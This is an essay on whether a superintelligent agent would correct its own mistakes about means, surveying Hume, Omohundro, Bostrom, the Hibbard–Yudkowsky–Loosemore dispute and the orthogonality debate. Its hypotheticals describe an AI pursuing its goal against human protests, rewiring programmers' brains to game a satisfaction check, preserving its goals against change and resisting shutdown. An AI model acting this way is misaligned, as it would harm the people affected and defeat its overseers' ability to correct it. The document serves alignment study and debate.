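# Would a superintelligent agent correct the mistakes in its own means to its ends?

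## The argument, the kinds of mistake and the definitions of superintelligence

AI alignment studies how to make AI systems pursue what people want them to pursue. Much of its theory concerns superintelligence, loosely an intellect far above human level, and treats such a system as an agent that has an end and chooses actions to bring it about. An end, also called a final or terminal goal, is something the agent pursues for its own sake. A means, also called a sub-goal or instrumental goal, is something it pursues because it expects this to serve an end. To predict how such an agent would behave, theorists have to decide how many mistakes about means to expect and how long they would last.

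Suppose an AI agent's only end is to make as many paperclips as possible, the standard example in this literature. Its factory throws away a third of the wire it buys as offcuts, although the agent owns a furnace that could cheaply turn them back into wire, so it makes fewer paperclips than it could. This is an error in means, which is a belief, plan, sub-goal or method that serves the agent's own end worse than an available alternative. Now suppose the agent stops the waste and goes on to buy all the steel in the country, while the factory's owner only wanted enough paperclips for the local stationers. This is an error in ends, which is a difference between the agent's end and what someone else, usually its designer, wanted that end to be. Although the owner has good reason to complain, the agent has no reason to change anything, because the steel lets it make more paperclips.

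Alignment theorists worry mostly about errors in ends, partly because many of them expect an agent to correct its own errors in means. An agent with a fixed objective keeps the same end while its beliefs, plans and abilities change. According to the self-correction argument, if such an agent is also very capable, it will notice and quickly fix whatever stands between it and its end, including its own mistakes. The reply is that being good at reaching a goal does not guarantee correct sub-goals.

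### From Hume to Omohundro

The asymmetry between the two kinds of error appears in Hume's *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739). Hume argued that reason alone never moves anyone to act. People use reason to trace causes and effects, but they need a desire to motivate them. A desire can therefore be unreasonable only if it rests on a belief in something that does not exist, or if the person misjudges causes and effects and chooses means that will not produce the end. In his notorious example, it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratched finger.

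Hume thought that correction is immediate in the two cases where criticism is possible. Once we perceive the false belief or the inadequate means, "our passions yield to our reason without any opposition". If someone longs for a fruit because they think it is delicious, the longing stops when they are convinced that it isn't. If they will an action because they suppose that it will bring about a good, they become indifferent to the action when they find out that it won't.

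This claim applies only when the person perceives the mistake, and Hume does not explain there how anyone comes to perceive it. A few paragraphs later he also grants that people often knowingly act against their own interest, because a violent passion of the moment can overpower a calm one. An agent with one fixed end has no rival passions, so it seems more likely than any human being to yield to reason as soon as it perceives a mistake, as Hume describes.

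The philosopher Nick Bostrom applied much of this picture to machines in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He takes intelligence to be roughly skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, though some philosophers dispute that general intelligence is only this. Bostrom argues that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal, and that an agent usually has reason to protect its final goals from change, since a future self with different goals would not pursue the present ones. He exempts sub-goals from this. In a parenthesis, he briefly states the self-correction argument when he says that an intelligent agent will "of course routinely want to change its subgoals" as it learns more.

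The AI researcher Steve Omohundro made the longer case in *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007), a paper published in 2008. He argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. These include drives to self-improve and to behave more like the rational agent of economic theory. He goes through the reasoning in *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the transcript of his conference presentation of the paper.

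He starts from a system that takes whatever actions are most likely to accomplish its goal. Those actions can include changing its own software and hardware. A better algorithm or a faster way of learning improves the system's performance for the rest of its existence, so such a change serves almost any goal very well. But a careless change could alter the goal itself, which would be a disaster by the standard of the present goal and would last just as long. The system therefore has reason to study itself closely before it changes anything.

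Omohundro's example of an irrationality is a person who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis. That person drives in circles, wasting time and energy without ever ending up better off by their own standards. According to a theorem in economics, an agent who avoids all losses of this kind behaves as if it were maximising expected utility, which means giving each outcome a number for its desirability, weighting each number by the outcome's probability, and choosing the action with the highest total. Competitors in markets and in evolution push agents towards rationality by exploiting such flaws, but only where a competitor is currently exploiting the flaw. A machine that inspects its own design can consider every possible flaw, and Omohundro says it has an incentive to eliminate them all "if it is not too expensive in terms of resources".

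Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, points out that an agent has reason to improve its efficiency early, because an improvement takes resources once and benefits the agent for the rest of its life. He calls irrationalities "opportunities for self-improvement" and describes rational systems as a kind of attracting surface towards which self-improving systems move. Omohundro (2008) compares this tendency to water finding its way downhill.

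Omohundro expects a powerful system only to approximate the best behaviour *for its level of resources*, which still allows for many mistakes. The rationality he describes is also mostly consistency. An agent with no circular preferences and with probabilities that add up correctly can still be wrong about whether offcuts melt.

The step from competence to consistency is open to doubt. Bales, in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation*, sets out the reasoning: an agent that does not maximise expected utility will accept some series of trades that ends in a guaranteed loss, being open to such trades plausibly impairs competence, and sophisticated systems are likely to act competently. The argument depends heavily on how far being open to such trades impairs competence. Bostrom observes that an agent who does not expect to meet a clever bookmaker, or who never bets, stands to lose little from some incoherent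 beliefs and saves the effort of correcting them.

### The argument as four conditions

None of these authors lists the premises that the conclusion needs, so what follows is a reconstruction. A capable agent with a fixed objective will correct an error in means quickly if:

1. the error counts as one by the agent's own end;
2. the agent can detect it;
3. the agent has a motive to fix it;
4. the agent can fix it in time and at acceptable cost.

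The agent's fixed objective is supposed to define what counts as an error and give the agent a motive to correct it, and its capability is supposed to let it detect and fix the error. All four conditions are needed, because an error can survive if any one is missing.

The example of the owner who wanted fewer paperclips shows why the standard for a mistake must be the agent's own. An agent can understand his complaint perfectly, agree that the output is not what he had in mind, and carry on, because only shortfalls in paperclips count as mistakes by its standard.

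Detection can fail however clever the agent is. In the comments under *Let's talk about "Convergent Rationality"*, a forum post that doubts whether intelligent systems generally become more rational, one reader describes an agent that is rational in every respect except that it is hard-coded to be certain that 51 is prime. (It is 3 times 17.) A reasoner who follows Bayes' rule revises the probability of a hypothesis $H$ after seeing evidence $E$ to

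$$P(H \mid E) = \frac{P(E \mid H)\,P(H)}{P(E)}.$$

If $P(H)$ is 1, then $P(E \mid H)$ equals $P(E)$, so $P(H \mid E)$ is also 1 for any evidence the agent had thought possible. More evidence therefore can't correct the belief. The commenter adds that if this agent builds a successor, it has no reason to hard-code the belief again, because it thinks any competent reasoner will work out that 51 is prime. The successor would then be free of an error that the agent could never find in itself.

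A separate condition about motive is needed because many powerful systems have no single decision-maker. An agent that has one, wants paperclips and sees that a mistake is losing it paperclips already has a motive to correct the mistake. Arbital, an online encyclopedia for which the alignment theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote many of the entries, gives a good example of the other case in *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency*. A company's share price often jumps right after it fires a chief executive or gives up a policy that many people in the market had known for years to be a mistake. Those people had no way to profit from correcting the mistake, so it persisted.

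A machine-learning program trained to classify test examples accurately could in principle score 100% by tampering with the test data until only one class was left. The convergent-rationality post reports, from its author's experience as a researcher, that typical programs of this kind do not seem to do so even when they have the opportunity. One could call this a missing motive, or deny that accuracy is one of the program's ends at all. The observation is informal, but it is a reason not to assume that a system trained to score well on some measure will do everything it can to raise its score.

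Correcting a mistake can also lose more than it gains. Suppose that starting up the furnace would stop production long enough to lose 60,000 paperclips, and that recycling would then add 1,000 a day. The change increases total output only if the factory has more than 60 days left to run. An agent with only a month left is right to keep throwing wire away, so the waste is not strictly an error. The agent also has to discover a mistake in time, since it gains little from learning what the furnace was for after selling it.

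Gallow argues in *Instrumental Divergence*, against both Omohundro and Bostrom, that something can be useful to have and still not be worth pursuing. He writes that being a billionaire would help him reach his ends, but he is not at all likely to try to become one, since he values the time it would take more than the money. An agent whose only goal is to fetch a quart of milk as soon as possible would be irrational to stop and improve its mind on the way to the shop. When Gallow models an agent with randomly drawn desires, he finds no general bias towards cognitive enhancement.

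People sometimes answer that a superintelligence would lose little by improving itself. Gallow responds that a loss is something the agent does not want, so the answer assumes something about the agent's desires. This response seems to dismiss the answer too quickly for the errors at issue here. If the end is paperclips, the loss is the paperclips not made during the repair, and an agent that works out the repair in a second loses fewer than one that needs a year. Bostrom also describes a case in which improvement would be very valuable, where an agent has fairly unbounded goals and is in a position to become the first superintelligence and shape the future to suit them. The paperclip agent might well be in that position. Gallow's distinction still holds, and the self-correction argument has to establish the harder half of it, that looking for the error is worthwhile.

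The value of looking for more information is hard for an agent to estimate. In decision theory, the value of a piece of information is how much it improves the expected results of one's decisions, and Bostrom notes that information which would change no decision has no value. But the agent has to estimate that improvement using its current beliefs. If it is mistakenly confident that offcuts cannot be recycled, it will put almost no value on an experiment with the furnace that could correct the mistake.

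### Four kinds of error in means

How well the conditions hold depends on the kind of mistake. Hume's two cases cover many mistakes, but finer distinctions are useful for a machine that plans and can alter its own reasoning.

- False beliefs. The agent thinks that a cheap alloy will bend without snapping. The world tends to expose errors like this, since the clips break, though only if the agent acts on the belief and inspects the result.
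- Bad plans. Every belief may be true and the plan still poor, because the agent never worked out a better combination. Omohundro's "resource balance principle" gives a test: another unit of resource should add the same amount to expected utility wherever it goes. If the next thousand dollars would yield 50,000 paperclips when spent on wire and 80,000 when spent on machines, money should move from wire to machines until the two figures meet.
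- Wrong sub-goals. The agent decides that it needs the largest possible stockpile of wire, and the wire rusts faster than the machines can use it. These errors are easy to miss because success at the sub-goal looks like progress. The stockpile grows every week.
- Faulty methods of reasoning or deciding. The agent treats every probability below 1% as zero, or has preferences that run in circles, or starts out certain that 51 is prime. One faulty method can produce any number of bad beliefs, plans and sub-goals. It is also the hardest kind to catch from the inside, since the agent may have to use the method in order to check it.

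The list of mistakes excludes bad luck. An agent that orders from the most reliable supplier has planned well even if the ship sinks, because a plan's quality depends on its prospects given what the agent could have known. A false belief does count as a mistake, even when the evidence supports it well, because it can still lead the agent to make fewer paperclips.

### What "superintelligence" implies about mistakes

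Whether a superintelligence would be free of such errors depends a good deal on what "superintelligence" means, and writers use at least four definitions of it or of intelligence.

The most common definition is the one in Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). It covers any mind, artificial or not, whose thinking is far better than that of human beings in "virtually all domains of interest", as quoted in AISafety.info's *What is "superintelligence"?*. The standard is human performance, which is full of mistakes, so an agent could make errors of all four kinds in every domain and still qualify, provided it did far better than people overall. "Virtually" also leaves room for a few domains where it does no better than people. Bostrom seems to accept this, since he says in the 2012 paper that an agent could be superintelligent without full instrumental rationality in every domain.

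Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, in *Universal Intelligence* (2007), define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and they give it a formula:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent and $\mu$ ranges over all computable environments, each of which sends the agent observations and rewards. $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1, and $K(\mu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, so simpler environments have more weight. By this measure, a superintelligence would be an agent that scores far above humans. Because the score is a weighted average, a high score again implies only that the agent's mistakes are rare or have little effect overall. An environment that takes 30 bits to describe has a weight of about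 one in a billion, so an agent that fails there completely loses at most that much from its score. Our own world presumably takes far more than 30 bits to describe, so failure here would lower the score even less.

Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019) defines an entity as intelligent to the extent that its actions are likely to achieve what it wants, given what it has perceived. An agent that was perfect by this standard would make the best use of its evidence, so it would not have bad plans or faulty methods. It could still hold false beliefs and choose wrong sub-goals where that evidence was misleading. Most agents would be less than perfect, so they could retain errors of any kind.

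Yudkowsky's notion of efficiency is the only one of the four that directly concerns mistakes. It is relative to an observer and has two parts. An agent is epistemically efficient relative to you if you can't predict the direction of the errors in its estimates. Arbital's example is the number of hydrogen atoms in a star. A superintelligence need not know the number, but you should never be able to predict that it will guess 10% too high, because it could have followed the same reasoning and corrected its guess. The idea is modelled on a liquid stock market, whose prices are often wrong but not in ways that outsiders can reliably predict over a month. An agent is instrumentally efficient relative to you if its strategy always does at least as well, by its own preferences, as the best strategy you can think of.

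This second half supports a particular kind of argument. Suppose someone claims that a paperclip maximiser would follow strategy X, but you can think of a strategy Y that you expect to produce more paperclips. If the agent is efficient relative to you, it will not follow X unless Y has a flaw that you missed or X is better than it looks. Such an agent would not run the wasteful factory, because anyone who hears about the furnace can see the improvement.

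Whether an agent counts as efficient depends on the observer. According to the Arbital entry, an ordinary player should regard a modern chess program as efficient at chess and attribute any odd-looking move to their own limits. A grandmaster with hours to study the position has better grounds to call a move a mistake. "Efficient" without qualification means efficient relative to all of humanity in all domains.

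If superintelligence means efficiency, then by definition a superintelligent agent makes no errors in its means that humans can see, and the self-correction argument doesn't need the four conditions. The question is then whether very capable agents would be efficient. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* lists efficiency in every domain as a result of general superintelligence, which the site defines as outperforming all humans on every cognitive problem. A reader of the efficiency entry offers a short proof of the same claim. Another commenter there objects that efficiency is sufficient for many interesting things but necessary for almost none, and a reply defending the concept concedes that people often assume efficiency when their conclusion needs much less.

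Under the definitions of Bostrom and of Legg and Hutter, a superintelligent agent has a low rate of error, which doesn't rule out any particular kind of error. Suppose that people get one decision in a hundred wrong and an AI agent gets one in ten thousand wrong. If the agent's errors are scattered at random, they are hard to exploit. But if they all come from one faulty method that fails in one type of situation, the agent fails every time that situation comes up, and an opponent who knows this can make it come up constantly. The average error rate depends on the mix of situations in which it was measured, so it can change when that mix does.

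Efficiency relative to humanity rules out errors that people could foresee or improve upon, but not errors that no human could notice. A factory that wasted a third of its wire in a way no engineer could spot would still count as efficient in this sense.

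## The machine told to make people happy

Suppose engineers build a very capable machine whose end is to maximise human happiness. The machine works out that drugs produce more pleasure than better lives do, so it puts everyone on a permanent drip. People protest, and it carries on. Most people feel that the machine has made a mistake, and a few have argued that no superintelligence could make it. They can be right only if drugging everyone is a mistake by the standard of the machine's own end.

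The story has several versions, and *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (Loosemore, 2014) quotes the best known. The psychologist Gary Marcus, writing in the *New Yorker* in 2012, imagined an all-powerful computer that maximises pleasure by putting us all on an intravenous drip of dopamine, a brain chemical involved in reward. In Luke Muehlhauser's version, a superintelligence finds it easier to rewire people to be happiest sitting quietly in jars than to maintain a utopia for people as they are now.

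### Tiny smiling faces

An older version is about smiles. In 2001 the computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed that intelligent machines should have an innate, unconditional love for all humans. Engineers would first build simple machines that learn to recognise happiness in faces, voices and body language. They would then hard-wire this ability into more powerful machines as a source of reward, so that those machines would learn to do whatever makes people happy.

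Yudkowsky objected to this in a book chapter he circulated in draft in 2006. A neural network trained on photographs of smiling and frowning people will classify any image as one or the other, but its engineers can only check the images they have. Nobody has tested it on a microscopic picture of a smiley face. If the network classifies that picture as a smile, and the machine later becomes able to build things from individual molecules, it can earn far more reward by filling the galaxy with tiny smiley faces than by making anyone happy.

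Hibbard (2006) answered in *Reply to AIRisk* that this story contradicts itself, because its machine is intelligent enough to control the galaxy but not intelligent enough to tell a tiny smiley face from a human face, which even a simple neural network could learn to do.

Yudkowsky (2006), in *Re: Two draft papers*, an email to several mailing lists, replied that Hibbard was measuring the machine's stupidity by how far it departed from what Hibbard himself wanted. The machine's general understanding of the world may be superb, but its reward comes from a separate ability to sort things, which is whatever its training left behind. The machine can know that a speck of carbon is not a person and still get its reward from the speck. Timing makes this worse, because the machine can't make molecular faces while it is weak, so nobody has reason to teach it that they don't count. By the time it can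 make them, its programmers' frowns count for almost nothing against the enormous number of faces.

Yudkowsky wrote in the same email, "The AI *is* the code". His 2008 blog post *Ghosts in the Machine* returns to this point with a beginner's program for adding up the price of apples and carrots. The program prints the total before calculating it, and the beginner expects the computer to correct the order because the right order is obvious. Yudkowsky thinks people make the same mistake about AI when they imagine a ghost inside the machine that reads the instructions and decides whether to follow them. Without such a ghost, nothing compares the code with its author's intention unless an author has written code to do so.

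Hibbard had changed his design by then. In a 2004 paper he proposed two learning processes that would run together. One would learn to recognise humans and their happiness, and agreement from the humans it currently recognised would reinforce it. The other would learn how to act. Yudkowsky saw no relevant difference between this and the old proposal. That seems too harsh, because people could now correct the recogniser while the machine was running. But the correction comes from whatever the machine currently recognises as human, so if it mistakes a picture of a smiling person for a human, the smile in the picture also counts as agreement.

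A perfect recogniser wouldn't solve the problem either. In a 2011 passage that Loosemore quotes, Yudkowsky supposes that engineers have somehow excluded every fake, and the machine then makes as many real smiling human faces as the available matter allows. Hibbard was probably right that a superintelligence could tell a face from a picture of one, but that ability doesn't determine which of them it would try to make.

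### Loosemore's self-repairing machine

Richard Loosemore, an AI researcher, took Hibbard's side in 2014 and tried to prove the stronger claim that a machine with this kind of flaw would notice and repair it without anyone's help.

Loosemore first argues that we would doubt the sanity of anyone who seriously proposed to make humanity happy by rewiring everyone to enjoy life in a bottle, so he finds it odd to call a machine superintelligent when it reaches the same conclusion. He also points out that a program doesn't need a ghost in the machine to examine its goals, because programmers could add "checking code" that compares the machine's motives with what the programmers say they intended.

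Yudkowsky called this kind of check an extremely good idea, but warned that programmers can get the checking code wrong as well. A machine that tries to maximise its programmers' satisfaction with the code might achieve more by rewiring their brains than by changing the code. Loosemore objects that a machine required to consult the programmers before acting would have to consult them before rewiring their brains.

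Loosemore and Yudkowsky seem to have different checks in mind. Loosemore's is a rule that the machine must ask before it acts. Yudkowsky's is a quantity for the machine to increase, and asking is only one way to increase it. Loosemore's rule prevents the surprise operation, as long as it covers everything the machine might do to influence the answer, including how it words the question.

Loosemore then blames the whole family of scenarios on an assumption about design. In what he calls Canonical Logical AI, each symbol stands for something definite in the world, and logical rules combine the symbols into statements with some degree of truth. A goal system holds explicit statements of the machine's goals, breaks them into sub-goals and picks whatever has the highest expected utility. His alternative, "swarm relaxation", is closer to a neural network. Its many small elements need not stand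 for anything in particular. They keep adjusting to one another to satisfy a large number of weak constraints, and the system's motives come out of the same process. Since no single statement defines the goal, one badly worded statement can't ruin the whole system. Loosemore notes that nobody has built a logical AI with human-level general intelligence, whereas the roughly seven billion people alive when he wrote were all swarm-relaxation intelligences.

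His central charge is that people who tell these stories take for granted a "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility". A system under this doctrine may reach an uncertain conclusion, say that a plan has an 80% chance of working. But having reached it, the system never asks whether its own reasoning has gone wrong, even when the evidence looks bad and its builders object. Loosemore thinks this is incredible in a superintelligence, which would know a great deal about how it can fail:

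- Some of its abstract concepts have no clear application. If it reaches a conclusion about infelicity, can it point to an infelicity?
- New information may overturn what it now believes.
- Its probabilities contain errors that it can't avoid.
- Updates to its reasoning engine may affect its conclusions in unexpected ways.
- Limited resources force it to cut searches short, and the answer may depend on where it stopped.

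The programmers tell the machine that the dopamine plan comes from this sort of error. According to Loosemore, the scenario only works if the machine answers "I don't care". But then it knows that its reasoning can fail and behaves as though it couldn't, and he believes that no coherent intelligence could tolerate this contradiction. He thinks it would instead turn itself into a swarm-relaxation system, which takes as much context into account as possible, and put the checking code in the most secure place it could. He concludes that even the worst-designed logical AI would never become the nanny with the dopamine drip.

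### Doubting the reasoning and doubting the end

A forum reply to Loosemore, *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?*, agrees that the doctrine is crazy but denies that Yudkowsky or Muehlhauser believes it. In their view, the machine understands the protests and updates its beliefs, but the protests don't change what it does.

A little notation shows how this is possible. Let $H$ be the measure of happiness in the machine's code, and let $e$ be all its evidence, including everything people have said to it. The machine chooses the action $a$ that maximises

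$$\mathbb{E}[H \mid a, e],$$

which is the amount of $H$ it expects from the action, given the evidence. A protest can change the choice only by changing that expectation.

Suppose the machine expects 100 units of $H$ from the drip and 20 from ordinary help such as curing diseases. A pharmacologist then tells it that people build up a tolerance to the drug and will soon feel nothing. If the machine is persuaded, it may lower its estimate for the drip to 10 and switch to curing diseases. It has then corrected an error in its means because it knew it was fallible. Suppose instead that another protester tells it that pleasure is not what anyone meant by happiness. The machine may be completely persuaded, but it still expects 100 units of $H$ from the drip and 20 from curing diseases, so it still chooses the drip.

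So the failings Loosemore lists do give the machine good reasons to double-check its reasoning, seek out context and listen to experts. It might even adopt swarm relaxation as a better way to form beliefs. But it would want the new design to keep the same final goal, since Bostrom's reason for protecting final goals still applies. On Loosemore's argument, then, we should expect the machine to keep drugging people to make them happy, but to be more careful about the dose.

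The item on his list about unclear concepts is different. If the machine's end is the word "happiness" and it has to work out what the word applies to, it can get its own end wrong. It then needs a standard for which interpretation is right. Protests matter a lot if that standard is human usage, but hardly at all if it is a file of labelled photographs.

Participants in this debate often sum up the gap between understanding and motive with the slogan that the genie knows but doesn't care. Even a genie that understands a wish completely, including what the wisher would have said with more time to think, must also want to act on that understanding. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* cites the slogan in discussing present AI systems, which begin by learning from a vast amount of human writing and so have to understand what people mean by "honesty" or "helpfulness" very early.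 That supports Hibbard on what such machines can recognise, and it removes one possible cause of the smiling-face disaster, which is that the machine has no good concept of happiness when engineers set its goal. The essay grants that a system could still have the concept without being motivated by it.

The engineers also cannot leave the machine to supply its own motive once it is clever enough. If they instruct it to adopt better values as soon as it understands what those are, they have to write that instruction, and the test for "better", into the first version, before either they or the machine fully understand what "better" means. A superintelligence could later tell them how they should have written the instruction, but it would already be acting on the original version.

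### Has Loosemore defined his way to the answer?

Loosemore may be using "superintelligent" in a way that guarantees his conclusion. If a machine counts as superintelligent only once it has noticed and removed every conflict between its code and its makers' intentions, then by definition no superintelligence runs the drip. Loosemore makes the reverse complaint about Legg and Hutter. He thinks intelligence should mean primarily what human beings already do, and that redefining it as achieving goals is a sleight of hand that lets a fanatical optimiser count as intelligent.

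The suspicion is partly justified. None of the definitions from Bostrom, Legg and Hutter, Russell, and Yudkowsky requires an agent to want what its designers wanted. Anyone may reserve the word for nicer machines, but that wouldn't make the machine with the drip any less powerful.

Still, Loosemore insists that he isn't relying on human values and is only holding the machine to ordinary standards of consistency. His argument goes wrong in the speech he writes for the programmers. They correctly tell the machine that its reasoning can produce conclusions which violently conflict with the evidence, but then call a design error that makes it act against their intentions "a perfect example of such an error". It is an example only if the machine's end was to follow their intentions. If its end is $H$ instead, and it correctly predicts that the drip will produce $H$, its conclusion doesn't conflict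 with the evidence.

### If the end is to do what people meant

Loosemore's argument works much better for a machine that does have this end. Say that the machine wants to bring about whatever its makers meant by happiness, and considers two interpretations. On one, they meant pleasure. On the other, they meant lives that people would choose for themselves. The drip scores 100 on the pleasure interpretation and −1,000 on the other, while curing diseases scores 20 on both. If the machine is 95% confident that its makers meant pleasure, it expects

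$$0.95 \times 100 + 0.05 \times (-1000) = 45$$

from the drip, so it prefers the drip to the cures. Then the makers object. Their objection is excellent evidence about what they meant, and if it brings the machine's confidence down to 50%, the drip's expected score falls to −450. With these numbers the machine changes its mind as soon as its confidence drops below about 93%.

For this machine, drugging everyone would be a mistake by its own standard, and replying "I don't care" would be irrational. Because it could be wrong about what people mean, it would have a reason to ask them before doing anything drastic. Actual designs of this sort may not work well, since the machine still has to notice its misunderstanding before it drugs anyone.

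Yudkowsky's warning about rewired programmers applies to a machine whose end is to hear them say they are satisfied, but not to one whose end is to satisfy their original intention. Operating on their brains can change what they say from now on, but not what they meant last year. Engineers would have to write the second end into the code instead of the first, and if they got it wrong, the machine would again have no reason of its own to correct the mistake.

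### A Go player that thinks about ethics

So far the machine's end has been the final standard. The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon doubt that it would stay that way in a truly intelligent machine. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, reconstruct the usual case that AI could cause human extinction as follows:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control.
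2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. Therefore superintelligent AI poses an existential risk for humanity.

They think that each premise is true if read charitably, but that the charitable readings use "intelligence" in two different senses, which makes the argument invalid. To escape human control, a machine needs *general* intelligence, like the human kind but greater. Bostrom's claim about goals, the orthogonality thesis, is plausible for *instrumental* intelligence, the ability to find means to a given goal.

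Müller and Cannon then try using the same sense of "intelligence" throughout, but instrumental intelligence alone doesn't look dangerous enough to them. Chess and Go programs already beat every human but threaten nobody, because they can't consider anything beyond the board. Omohundro had imagined a chess computer that becomes dangerous by thinking about its electricity supply and its opponent's psychology. Müller and Cannon think such a machine has learned to change its "frame", its view of what is relevant to the problem. A foot soldier looks for good ways to carry out an order, while a general has to keep working out what the problem is and may decide to lose a battle to win the war.

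But a machine that can do this ought to be able to ask whether its goal is worth pursuing, as people often do. An adult playing chess with a small child may realise that the point is for both of them to enjoy it, and let the child win.

Müller and Cannon illustrate this with AlphaGo+++, an imaginary, massively improved version of the Go program AlphaGo. On the usual account, it can work out that it won't win if somebody turns it off, that it could rob a bank to bribe its opponent, and that killing all humans would improve its chances. Yet it apparently can't work out that some things are more important than winning at Go, that keeping a promise is better than breaking it, or that killing all humans has negative utility, other things being equal. Müller and Cannon find this line arbitrary, and ask why a machine that can see that electricity is relevant would never see that ethics is.

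Müller and Cannon consider two ways to repair the argument. One could hold that no goal is better than any other, so reflection has nothing to discover, or that the machine discovers the moral truth but isn't motivated by it. They think that anyone who relies on either assumption should state and defend it. They also allow that a merely instrumental AI could do very serious damage if people design or use it badly. That is a large concession, because the machine with the drip only needs to be an instrumental AI.

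If they are right about general intelligence, we can't treat the agent's objective as fixed in the self-correction argument. An agent that can reason its way out of its objective might correct errors in its ends as well as its means, but we could no longer predict its behaviour by asking what best serves its original objective.

### Häggström's reply

The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks a single notion of intelligence is enough for the whole argument. In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), he agrees that a superintelligence must be able to reflect on its final goals, because people can. He expects it to reflect on its sub-goals constantly, since choosing good ones is a hallmark of intelligence. He leaves open how often it would reconsider its final goal, but suspects this depends on its design.

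Häggström then asks what would happen if a paperclip maximiser did wonder whether it should preserve ecosystems instead. It would need a criterion for comparing the two goals. Since it still wants paperclips, it would ask which goal leads to more of them, and the answer would nearly always be its current goal. The exceptions he has in mind are bargains and threats. For example, a more powerful AI that cares about ecosystems captures the maximiser and offers it a deal. If the maximiser adopts the new goal, its captor will maintain a mountain-sized heap of $10^{17}$ paperclips. If it refuses, its captor will smash it and destroy every paperclip it finds. The maximiser rewrites its goal because doing so yields more paperclips.

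Häggström points out that "accessible" is ambiguous in the claim that some thoughts are not accessible to AlphaGo+++. A claim is weakly accessible to an agent if the agent can think about whether it is true, and strongly accessible if the agent can also conclude that it is. Anything a human can consider is weakly accessible to a superintelligence. But intelligent agents are good at rejecting falsehoods, so the claim that the moon is made of green cheese becomes less strongly accessible as an agent gets smarter.

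Häggström says that to an agent that only wants to win at Go, negative utility means fewer wins. If killing all humans leaves the number of wins unchanged, its utility is exactly zero. The claim that killing all humans has negative utility is then false, and a superintelligent Go player will reject it.

This is a bit quick, because Müller and Cannon didn't mean utility in the machine's sense. In *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid?*, a forum discussion of their paper, they explain that in a related item on the list they meant pleasure and pain, as Bentham did. But Häggström has an answer to that too. If killing all humans would reduce the world's balance of pleasure over suffering, or break more of the Ten Commandments, the Go player can work that out, and its likely reaction is "Yes, but so what". One reader in the forum discussion remarks that agents can consider any proposition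 without being moved by it. Müller and Cannon maintain there that, on their interpretation, the orthogonality thesis rules out even considering it. Few defenders of the thesis seem to hold a view that strong.

Another reader in that discussion tries to imagine the Go player's point of view. In this reader's scenario, someone has locked everyone you love in a secret prison and put you into a simulation full of realistic figures with no inner life. Your loved ones will go free if white wins a certain game of Go there, and will be tortured forever if black wins. You would bribe or get rid of the figure playing black without much hesitation. If another figure told you that some things matter more than this game, you would understand it perfectly well but wouldn't be persuaded.

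### If there are moral truths

Häggström does see one way Müller and Cannon could be right. An objectively true morality would have to exist, any sufficiently intelligent agent would have to be able to discover it, and the discovery would have to compel the agent to act accordingly. Philosophers dispute all three claims. Häggström calls the combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order" and is sceptical of it, but admits that most of his own reasoning would fail if it were true. He had argued that a machine that switches to a worthier goal was never really a paperclip maximiser. He concedes that this reply is somewhat circular, because it assumes that a superintelligence can have a stable goal of maximising paperclips, which is part of what is in dispute.

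Dung, in *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?*, gives a common reason to expect intelligence to bring moral competence with it. Smarter people tend to reason better and know more, and this should extend to morality. Very few of the great scientists of the twentieth century supported the Nazis, although Werner Heisenberg may be an exception. This is weak evidence about machines, because the scientists started out with some decent motives from human instincts and a human upbringing. In *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence*, Fox and Shulman (2010) examine several routes from greater intelligence to better behaviour, including that kindness might serve an agent's own goals and that an agent might come to value human welfare for itself. They judge these routes insufficient, or unlikely to occur unless someone deliberately designs the system for it.

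Even the tall order would not guarantee that people survive. Häggström notes that if the true morality were to maximise pleasure, a superintelligence would have strong moral reasons to turn all available matter into whatever feels the most pleasure per kilogram, and human brains are surely not the best design for that. The dopamine drip would then be a mistake only because it produced too little pleasure. There may also be intermediate cases, where reflection leads agents with different starting goals to a handful of possible final ones. Häggström concludes that the chance that the tall order is true lowers the risk of an AI catastrophe, but not to zero.

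### Ends that the machine has to learn

Häggström's paperclip maximiser starts with an exactly defined end. The philosopher Steve Petersen doubts that an agent with an interesting end could start out that way. In *Superintelligence as superethical*, Petersen (2016) asks whether staples count as paperclips, or clips 20 nanometres long, or clips so flimsy that they snap in use. He also asks whether a clip still counts if nobody can ever use it, because all the paper and people have gone into making more clips. Programmers can't answer every such question in advance, so the machine must learn its end, and Petersen thinks that learning an end amounts to reasoning about it.

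Petersen sees a difficulty here, which he calls Hume's dilemma. If the machine changes its end for a reason, the standard behind that reason seems to have been its real end all along. If it has no reason, the change is arbitrary and the machine has learned nothing. Petersen answers that some practical reasoning fills in the details of a vague end. The standard for doing this well is coherence, meaning that the agent's beliefs and goals fit together. For example, a goal that both requires and forbids paperclips under 20 nanometres has to be revised. Petersen argues that coherence is substantial enough to guide an agent but too formal to be a goal itself. He finds the same kind of reasoning in a value-learning scheme that Bostrom discusses. In that scheme, the machine weights many possible utility functions by how likely each is to be the right one, as in the example of the two meanings of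 happiness. Petersen grants that nobody knows how to specify what makes a function the right one.

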